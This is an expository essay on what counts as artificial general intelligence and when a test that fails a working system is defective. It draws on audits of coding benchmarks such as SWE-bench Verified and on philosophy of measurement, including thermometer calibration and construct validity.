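# What counts as an AGI, and when a test that rejects a working system is a bad test

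## What a test of general intelligence claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad competence of the kind people have, unlike a narrow system such as a chess program, which may beat every living player but can do nothing else. There is no agreed definition beyond this rough description. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that some people claim AGI has already arrived and others that it is decades away, and that both groups often argue from overlapping evidence. They disagree partly about what the machines can do and partly about what would show that a machine is an AGI.

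### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that such a system need not be conscious.

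The phrase spread from a different source. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, dates the suggestion to 2001 and says Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

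The term had two meanings almost from the start. Gubrud's AGI takes over people's work, while the AGI in Goertzel and Pennachin's book has to learn things nobody prepared it for. A machine trained in advance for every existing job might fit Gubrud's description but not the book's.

Goertzel himself criticizes the term "AGI" because no real system is totally general and, outside some abstract mathematics, nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions and found no standard one. But they thought many of the definitions expressed the same idea in different words, and they summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

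Aguilera Briones is much less hopeful. He compares three recent proposals: Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by depth and breadth of performance; a psychometric proposal, which compares a system's abilities with those of a well-educated adult; and a measure by the AI researcher François Chollet of how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks these measure three different quantities rather than the same one in three ways. He and Legg and Hutter could both be right, because almost anyone can accept a general definition based on goals and environments, but it is harder to agree on which goals and environments to test and how much practice the system may have had. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out a similar problem with "human-level", since people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare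 a machine with them.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that more evidence about machines would not settle what counts as AGI, because the definitions partly reflect different values. They list eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on data that the system did not see in training. They conclude that the field should stop aiming at AGI. The disagreement alone does not support that conclusion, since people can use an ambiguous word safely if they say which meaning they intend. Often they don't, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI has arrived to this omission.

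### Definition, criterion, test, benchmark

"A test for AGI" can mean several different things, and the framework of Burnell and colleagues can illustrate all of them.

A *definition* states what makes something an AGI. Burnell and colleagues describe a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and that description can serve as the definition here. The definition alone doesn't provide a way to find out whether a particular machine qualifies.

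A *criterion* is a rule for deciding whether something is an AGI. It need not describe what makes something an AGI. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. For illustration, a criterion based on this comparison could count a system as an AGI if it scores above the median adult in all ten faculties, though they do not propose this pass mark. They conclude only that such a system matches at least half of the people in the sample and would probably do well in many real settings. They think even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny.

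A *test* is a procedure that applies a criterion and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Here the tester gives the system and a group of people the same range of tasks for each faculty, with the same instructions and tools, and calculates the percentage of people the system outperforms.

A *benchmark* is a test with a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. A memory benchmark might consist of 500 questions about documents the system read earlier, with a point for each correct answer. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are inadequate for their purpose. They find large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so a system may have seen the answers in training.

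Each of these steps can be wrong independently of the others. Lucky guesses might raise scores on the 500 questions, the median adult might be the wrong pass mark, or the ten faculties might leave out something that matters. A critic who calls the test "wrong" could mean any of these, and each needs a different fix.

In psychology, a test is *valid* to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains "construct validity" for language model benchmarks in roughly the same way. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a sequence from the social sciences that runs from a background concept with various interpretations, to a systematised concept that fixes one of them, to a measuring instrument, and then to the resulting measurements. On this account, a designer has to fix the concept before anybody can validate the instrument. But the same paper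 cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks rested on a contested definition or on none, and a little under half came with no reported justification or evidence of validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that unless the designer has stated the concept precisely, it is hard to tell a failure of measurement from a disagreement about the concept.

One could define intelligence as whatever the test measures. Legg and Hutter's collection includes the best-known attempt, by the psychologist Edwin Boring: "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." If that were true, no intelligence test could be wrong, because its results would be correct by definition. Anyone who complains that an AGI test has failed a good system is assuming that Boring was mistaken.

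Most proposals for recognising an AGI use one of five kinds of criterion:

- Conversation: Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people cannot tell it from a human being by talking with it.
- Compression: a system is more intelligent the more briefly it can encode information without losing any of it.
- Work: Nils Nilsson, whom Goertzel quotes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), held that human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks that people perform for pay.
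- Lists of abilities: a system has to reach some standard on each of a number of separate abilities, or on a total across them.
- Learning unfamiliar tasks: what counts is how well a system picks up tasks that it has not met before, which is the idea behind Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and evidence

Someone who proposes a criterion for AGI may mean it as a necessary condition, a sufficient condition, or both. A *necessary condition* is one that every AGI meets, so a system that fails it is not an AGI. A *sufficient condition* is one that only AGIs meet, so a system that meets it is an AGI. In many countries, being at least 18 is necessary for voting but not sufficient, since a 40-year-old foreign visitor can't vote.

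Necessary conditions for general intelligence are hard to establish because humans are the only undisputed example. All generally intelligent beings so far have slept, but hardly anyone would make sleep a requirement. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) tries to avoid mistaking incidental human traits for requirements by keeping a candidate condition only if any general intelligence would need it. This is the right criterion, but with only one example to study, nobody can tell whether a condition meets it by counting cases.

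A test can err in two ways. It can fail a system that is generally intelligent, which is a *false rejection*, or pass one that is not, which is a *false admission*. A single false rejection refutes the claim that passing is necessary for being an AGI, and a single false admission refutes the claim that passing is sufficient. Neither kind of error affects the other claim.

There is also a weaker claim, that the result of a test is evidence. Suppose there are 100 systems, 20 of them general, and a test gives these results:

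| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not general | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The 8 general systems that fail are false rejections, so passing the test is not necessary for being general. The 4 passes among the 80 systems that are not general are false admissions, so passing is not sufficient either. The results are still useful evidence. A system picked at random has a 20% chance of being general, but that chance rises to 75% if it passes (12 of 16) and falls to about 10% if it fails (8 of 84).

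General systems pass the test 60% of the time (12 of 20) and the others 5% (4 of 80), so a pass is twelve times as likely from a general system. Before the test, the odds that a given system was general were 1 to 4. Multiplying by twelve gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, which is the 75% again. A fail is weaker evidence than a pass. General systems fail 40% of the time and the others 95%, so a fail is only a little over twice as likely from a system that is not general.

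A test can also satisfy one of the strong claims and be useless. If a test passes all 100 systems, it makes no false rejections, so passing is a necessary condition, but a pass leaves the chance that a system is general at 20%. If instead it passes one general system and fails the other 99, passing is sufficient, but 19 of the 99 that fail are general, so a fail only lowers the chance from 20% to about 19%. A single exception can stop passing from being necessary or sufficient, but how much a result should change anyone's opinion depends on the number and kind of exceptions.

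The 75% depends on what share of the tested systems are general. If the same pass rates apply to 1,000 systems of which 20 are general, 12 of the 20 pass, and so do 49 of the other 980. Only 12 of the 61 passes, about 20%, then come from general systems. Two people who agree on how often a test errs can therefore draw different conclusions from the same pass, if one of them thought AGI likely beforehand and the other thought it very rare.

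Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, takes the weak view of tests in general. Any practical test has to use particular problems, and choosing them introduces a bias, so each test "contributes evidence" without settling the question. He recommends relying on many tests. This helps only if their errors are at least partly independent, because ten tests that all fail the same 8 general systems are little better than one.

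### Evidence from outside the test

The example starts with a list of which systems are general. Nobody has such a list for real machines, so to find even one error in a test's results, a critic needs some other way to tell whether a system is general.

A *working system* is one that has been shown, by evidence other than the test in question, to do a wide range of tasks well. The evidence must be independent of the test to avoid circular reasoning. Suppose a machine does badly on a reasoning benchmark, and the benchmark's defenders conclude that it can't really work, whatever its users report. If the score can overrule all other evidence, no machine's performance could ever show that the benchmark was faulty, and the defenders have returned to Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever the tests measure. The reasoning is also circular when a company cites its system's high score to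 show that the system works, then cites the working system to show that the benchmark is sound.

Measurement specialists call this requirement *criterion validity*, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as agreement between a test's scores and some external criterion of the thing measured. For a working system, the external evidence might be a record of tasks completed for people who needed them done, or results on tests built from different material. A second benchmark with many of the same questions would add very little. The evidence doesn't have to come from commercial use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues, in "Levels of AGI", consider the potential to replace human labour enough, since law, ethics or safety may keep a capable system out of service.

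A system can work without being generally intelligent. Wang, for one, would accept that a system works and still deny that it is intelligent. He calls a system's problem-solving ability at time t, S(t), its skill, and places intelligence closer to S′(t), the rate at which that ability changes with experience. A finished program that never learns has S′(t) = 0, however high S(t) may be. In his view, a long record of tasks done well is evidence of skill but leaves open how much intelligence the system has.

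A test has wrongly rejected a working system only if the system that failed is the same one that works. Modern systems consist of a model and a *harness*, the software that passes the model tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because a result for the bare model would not represent what people use. They concede that, awkwardly, a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, much as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator. If a model does its users' work with a good harness but fails a benchmark without one, the benchmark's critic has evidence about two different systems and has not yet shown that the benchmark rejected a working one.

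## The argument that a test is defective if it rejects a working system

In April 2007, subscribers to a mailing list for AGI researchers discussed how to recognise an AGI. Matt Mahoney favoured a test based on text compression, which people cannot carry out in the way a computer does. David Clark objected that a test people can't pass is a poor one. He wrote that the point was to recognise something near human-level intelligence, and that a test so hard that it fails "obviously intelligent and useful programs" would have little value. Ben Goertzel quoted the exchange from Mahoney's email of 19 April in a reply.

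Whether a test may fail people is a separate question. Clark's remark about programs is a general principle for judging tests, and Mahoney's answer did not refute it. People would fail a compression test because they cannot repeat a calculation exactly. A compressor estimates how probable a text is and chooses a code to match, and the program that restores the text has to arrive at exactly the same estimate. Human neurons are too noisy for that. Mahoney replied that repeating a calculation is trivial for a deterministic machine, and that the hard part is working out good estimates. A requirement that people cannot meet therefore need not stop an intelligent program. This is a fair reply for ordinary computers, but it would not help a machine with components as noisy as neurons, which might be as intelligent as a person and fail for the same reason.

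Clark also used the wrong word when he called the Turing test "obviously not sufficient for AGI". He asked why an AGI would spend its time learning to lie, get sums wrong and fake a bad memory. An AGI that doesn't learn these things fails the test, so his reasons show that passing is not *necessary*. To show that passing is not sufficient, he would have needed a machine that passes without being an AGI. Mahoney agreed with Clark's reasons and didn't correct the word.

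### The argument in four steps

Clark stated his principle in a sentence. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. The test's supporters claim that passing it is a necessary condition for being an AGI.
2. Independent evidence shows that a certain system is generally intelligent.
3. That system fails the test.
4. So passing the test is not a necessary condition for being an AGI.

The argument is valid. If every AGI passes the test and this system is an AGI, then it must pass, but it failed. Anyone who wants to keep the test as a necessary condition has to dispute step 2 or step 3. Anyone who doesn't consider the test a necessary condition can say that step 1 misdescribes their view.

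The argument doesn't apply to a test offered only as a sufficient condition. In his reply, for example, Goertzel did not disagree with "awesome compression abilities" as a test for "advanced AGI". If he meant that a machine with such abilities would be an advanced AGI, then a more modest AGI that compresses badly is no counterexample. People who offer a test only as a sufficient condition can accept any number of failures by good systems, but they can't later cite a failure as proof that a machine is not an AGI, because that inference requires passing to be necessary.

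Step 2 is usually the weakest. Clark wrote "intelligent and useful", but a payroll program is useful to thousands of people and does only one thing. A working system might not be general, and Wang would not call it intelligent if it never learned. "Obviously" is also a problem, because people need a test only when a machine's intelligence is in doubt, and in those cases the independent evidence is doubtful too. Clark's principle is still useful for checking a test in advance on clear cases, as one checks a thermometer in melting ice, where the temperature is already known. But when the test and the other evidence conflict in a doubtful case, the four steps don't help anyone decide which to trust.

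Step 3 can go wrong because of how somebody ran the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, evaluates models on a set of 500 programming problems named SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it leaves out 16 of them because they do not run reliably on its machines; some such problems need a network connection. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, test environments and limits on how much text a model could process, and the models it re-evaluated scored significantly higher. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes UTBoost, another audit of the same benchmark, in which the auditors changed 79 verdicts just by repairing the software that reads the test logs. In cases like these the criterion may be fine, and the remedy is to run the test properly.

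Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than Clark's, because passing a test that rejects some AGIs can still be sufficient for being an AGI, or good evidence of it. Clark said the purpose of a test was to recognise intelligence, and a test that recognises only some intelligent machines partly serves that purpose.

### Coding benchmarks, where independent evidence exists

Programming benchmarks illustrate the argument well because people can examine code without relying on the benchmark's result.

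SWE-bench (2023) takes its problems from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the system has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. A patch counts as correct only if it passes them all. The developers who originally fixed the problem wrote these tests to check their own solution.

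The four steps now concern a patch instead of the system, and whether it is correct instead of whether it is generally intelligent. Under the scoring rules, a patch must pass the hidden tests to count as correct. If an engineer can establish that a patch solves the reported problem even though it fails those tests, then passing them isn't necessary for a patch to be correct.

OpenAI knew of this danger by 2024, when it had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.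 At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, a hidden test for the pylint project imports a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the description did not mention. The developers of the mathematics library sympy had fixed three faults in one function at the same time. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

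The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500. That is a fairer figure for the benchmark than 59.4%, because OpenAI picked problems that its model kept failing, and a broken test is one reason a model keeps failing. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of the sample and note that the audit had no peer review. But 16% may be too low, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

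Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from outside the company. They had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read each problem's description and hidden tests, and they flagged a problem only if both models judged that a reasonable correct patch could fail the tests. On 206 problems already classified using other evidence, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 problems, or 23%.

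Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the flagged tests wherever they required something the description didn't specify. Of 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% now passed. This doesn't prove that all of those patches were correct, because weakening any test lets more patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those problems also passed. Most of these came from five problems, and in four of them, the patches they inspected had missed a case that the original test was right to include. They therefore treat their corrected scores as upper bounds.

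Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but had previously put its error rate at 5–10%. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three of the software projects to review a small sample of patches that had failed the hidden tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 problems. That sample is too small to rule out a much higher rate. METR also used a stricter standard. It asked whether a maintainer would accept the patch into the project, and maintainers turn down working code that is badly written. The share of faulty tests is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a factor of several. But one real counterexample, such as `get_annotation`, is enough for the argument.

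Overly strict tests can also favour the wrong candidates. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. So a model that remembers the published code may pass tests that a better programmer who has never seen that code would fail.

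OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks with more detailed descriptions. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code and read the surrounding files examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher who reviewed their summaries judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

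This 30% includes tasks with tests so lenient that incomplete patches pass, so it is not a rate of false rejection. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Subtracting these tasks leaves roughly 25% by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents' for tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit requirements and descriptions that mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a system that follows the instructions fails.

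An outside critic had found similar problems five months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from the language model Claude. The most common fault in the tests was that they were too lenient. But in one task from a project called flipt, the original developers had implemented "is not one of" to do the same thing as "is one of", and their tests expected the wrong answer, so any correct patch would fail.

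### Why the case is harder to make for AGI

The auditors of these benchmarks had two advantages: each problem came with a written description of what the code should do, and they could run the code to check whether it did.

Even so, the verdicts depended on human judgment. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a patch may fail because it is wrong or because the test is too strict. To decide which, somebody has to compare the patch with a description in ordinary English, and people disagree about whether the two match. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each patch. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%). The maintainers in METR's study, who did not know who had written each patch, would have accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had already accepted.

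AGI has no description to argue over. A critic can run a machine on many tasks to show that it works, but to get from there to step 2, the critic needs a definition of AGI that the test's supporters accept. Without one, a supporter can accept every result and still deny that the machine is general. A software engineer couldn't reasonably defend the two-space test that way, because the description specifies one space.

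The argument can still succeed if both sides agree beforehand on what would show that a system is general. That standard is then much like the problem description, and a machine that meets it but fails the test is a real counterexample.

### What happens when testers make a test easier

Loosening a test that rejects good systems isn't a complete solution, because the test may also accept bad ones. In coding benchmarks, the tests that reject correct patches also accept bad ones. The tests that *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added to SWE-bench Verified rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. METR's maintainers would have turned down about half of the passing patches they reviewed, even after an adjustment for how often they turned down human-written patches. Some of those passing patches had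 bugs, and others were only untidy.

Making a test stricter tends to make it reject more working programs, and loosening it tends to let more faulty ones pass. Before Yu and colleagues published their stricter tests, they inspected all 500 problems and found 53 in which the new tests depended on peculiarities of the original developers' fix. They had to revise or remove those tests. One of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu loosened, for pylint, accepts any absolute file path that names the program, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

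Better tests can reduce both errors, but writing them takes more than moving the pass mark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports a comparison by the company Datacurve of 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro with 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve found that the graders for SWE-bench Pro rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve was grading its own product against a competitor's and used a language model to decide which solutions were correct, so the size of the difference needs an independent check.

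Chuck Esterbrook had worried about false rejection on the same mailing list as Clark and Mahoney. He wrote that an AGI might fail the Turing test because it had too little processing power, no human experience or only primitive language. He thought it would be a pity to miss such a "baby AGI", and asked whether anyone could devise a series of tests that, if a system passed them, would show it was very probably an AGI.

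An easier test would reject fewer general systems, but it might not give him that high probability. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 imaginary systems are general, and the test passes 12 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. Suppose an easier version passes 18 of the general systems and 20 of the others. False rejections drop from 8 to 2, while false admissions rise from 4 to 20. Failing is now stronger evidence that a system isn't general, because only 2 of the 62 systems that fail are general, compared with 8 of 84 before. But passing is weaker evidence that a system is general, because only 18 of the 38 systems that pass are general, or 47%, down from 75%.

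Goertzel replied to Esterbrook that the tests an AGI builder would naturally use are too easy to game. His team had spent months getting its system, Novamente, to learn to play fetch, but anyone who only wanted a program that plays fetch could write one with far less effort. He said ordinary machine learning algorithms could also solve computer versions of the tests psychologists use to assess children's development, in a way he thought had nothing to do with how a general intelligence would solve them. He still considered such tests useful to people sincerely trying to build an AGI, since they have no reason to game them.

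For everyone else, he tentatively suggested having children and AIs control the same character in a simulated world while child psychologists questioned it through a simulated teacher. The psychologists would judge the AI's level of development, regardless of whether it seemed human.

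## Whether to give up the test or the verdict on the system

Suppose Goertzel's psychologists question an AI for months and decide that it is generally intelligent. It then fails a test that had seemed sound. If nobody made a mistake in running the test, either the psychologists are wrong about the AI or passing isn't necessary for general intelligence. The four-step argument against the test doesn't settle which, because anyone who trusts the test more than the psychologists can reverse it and conclude that the psychologists misjudged the AI.

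Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction usually follows from several beliefs together, so when it fails, at least one of them is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds the same problem in benchmarks for language models. An unexpected score may mean that the benchmark is bad, that the theory of the ability is wrong, or both.

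### Starting from rules or from cases

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, describes a more general version of the difficulty, which he takes from Montaigne. People need a good procedure to tell true appearances from false ones. But to know that the procedure is good, they have to check its results, and they can't do that unless they already know which appearances are true. Testing for AGI is circular in the same way, because people want a test to sort machines into general and not general, but they can't know that it sorts correctly unless they have already sorted some machines.

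Chisholm considers three responses. A sceptic concludes that nobody can get started. A "methodist" starts with a rule and accepts whatever verdicts follow from it. A "particularist" starts with clear cases and looks for a rule that fits them.

Chisholm's main examples of methodists are John Locke and David Hume, whose rule was that knowledge has to come from sense experience. Hume applied it so strictly that he could not claim to know that there are trees or houses. Thomas Reid compared this to following a good road until it ends in a coal pit, where even a poor judge can see that something went wrong. G. E. Moore replied by holding up his hand and rejecting any theory on which he couldn't know that it was a hand. Chisholm sides with Reid and Moore because he considers a sweeping rule arbitrary when there are no cases to support it.

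Clark's complaint about tests that fail "obviously intelligent" programs is particularist. Moore's example works because nobody seriously doubts that he has a hand. The comparably clear cases for AGI are ordinary adults, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, so a particularist can confidently reject a test that passes a calculator. Chisholm's method does not support starting from a machine whose intelligence is disputed.

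Experts might decide the doubtful cases. In *Lakatosian Particularism*, Sankey describes how the philosopher Imre Lakatos used the value judgements of leading scientists to compare theories of scientific method, and likens this to Chisholm's approach. This approach would not work for AGI because leading researchers disagree about particular machines.

Chisholm admits that his answer begs the question against sceptics and methodists. He thinks that every answer begs the question and that it is better to say so.

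### Adjusting both

In 1955, Nelson Goodman described a less one-sided method, which people use to justify rules of inference. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls used the method in ethics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called the end of the process *reflective equilibrium*, the point at which the rules and the judgements about cases fit together and there is no reason to change either.

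In the audits of SWE-bench Verified, auditors rejected the test when a correct patch failed only because of a function's name, but Aggarwal and Hu rejected a patch that had passed a loosened test when it turned out to have missed a case.

A weakness of reflective equilibrium is that two people can apply it carefully and reach different conclusions. It allows them to revise either the test or the verdict on the system, but doesn't specify how much to revise each. Someone certain that no machine can think could revise each test until every machine failed it, and still hold consistent opinions.

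In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap set four requirements for a related task, replacing a vague concept with an exact one, which he called *explication*. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it helps people state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

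An exact concept does not have to match the everyday one perfectly. In older English, a whale was a fish. Zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales because the remaining animals have far more in common, and hardly anyone now thinks they were wrong. Adopting an exact concept of general intelligence could likewise lead us to revise some everyday verdicts about machines, and a machine that everybody had called general might turn out not to be.

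But the zoologists' concept has this authority because it proved fruitful. Exactness alone does not give a proposed measure of AGI the same authority, and a critic can reasonably ask what else the measure helps to predict. In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected to explication itself, comparing it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. If people want to know whether machines have the kind of intelligence they recognise in each other, an exact measure of something else will not tell them.

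### How people learned to trust thermometers

Carnap also gave the example of temperature, as an exact replacement for "warm". *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how scientists checked thermometers without relying on thermometers they had not yet checked.

The early makers marked 0 and 100 on a thermometer by putting it in melting ice and then in boiling water, and divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at both ends and disagreed in the middle. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives these readings in degrees Celsius:

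| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of the three liquids can expand evenly as it gets warmer. To find out which one, if any, does, an experimenter would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer known to be right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. One solution is to say that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature, so none of the readings is wrong. Boring took the same view of intelligence tests.

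Water was easy to rule out as a thermometer liquid. It contracts as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C, so the column in a water thermometer falls at first when taken out of ice. Nobody needs an exact scale to know that a jar of meltwater in a warm room isn't getting colder. As a particularist would expect, this clear case was reason enough to reject the instrument.

The boiling point shows a correction in the other direction. It was one of the standards for marking thermometers, but the same thermometer could give different readings in different pots of boiling water. A steady thermometer was enough to show that boiling water was not always equally hot, even if the observer didn't know which reading was correct. According to the NYU notes, the Royal Society of London set up a committee on the problem in 1776, which recommended a standard air pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. It also told experimenters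 to submerge the whole thermometer, so that the mercury in the stem would be as hot as the mercury in the bulb. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) says that scientists first had to make phenomena stable enough to serve as standards.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault could make this check without knowing the true temperature, and AI researchers can do something similar. If a model's score changes a lot when the same questions appear in a different format, at least one of the two scores is misleading.

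Agreement between different kinds of instrument is stronger evidence. A mercury thermometer can't measure mercury's freezing point. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured it with a thermocouple, which uses the electric current across a heated junction of two metals. He got −40.5°C, according to the NYU notes, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. The accepted value today is about −38.8°C, so all seven instruments were off by more than a degree even though they agreed closely.

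### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem with attributes that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct. Its meaning comes from a network of laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. To validate a test of anxiety, for example, a researcher checks whether the scores rise and fall with other signs of anxiety, such as sweating palms or friends' ratings of tenseness, and are unrelated to things anxiety shouldn't affect.

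"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes how people can come to trust a test over the evidence that first supported it. People first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of warmth, and today they trust it over their skin. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first gained acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists kept the score and looked for what was holding him back at school.

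Binet's scale had half a century of results behind it by the time of those three teachers. In its first year, a strong disagreement with teachers would have discredited it. Most AI benchmarks are much closer to that first year, so a defender of an AGI test has less reason to treat a working system's users like those teachers. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about 35% came with a comparison to other benchmarks of similar things and 31% with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Freiesleben concludes that when theory and scores conflict, we should often doubt the benchmark first. This seems right for now, though a well-tested benchmark could earn more trust.

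Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. A researcher may revise the test or the theory, but must then check the revision against fresh data, because it may fit only the peculiarities of the results that prompted it. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that people who mean different things by a construct can't validate a test together. If one person counts only open assault as aggression and another includes hidden hostility, the same evidence may support a test for one of them and count against it for the other.

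*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies these ideas to scores from 53 models. It collects results on 56 benchmarks, sets aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compares how the other 48 rank the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't.

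BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

The format of a benchmark also mattered. The researchers compared multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers marked by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Several benchmarks that all give the same system high scores may therefore be less independent than they look, because any flaw in a shared format would affect them all.

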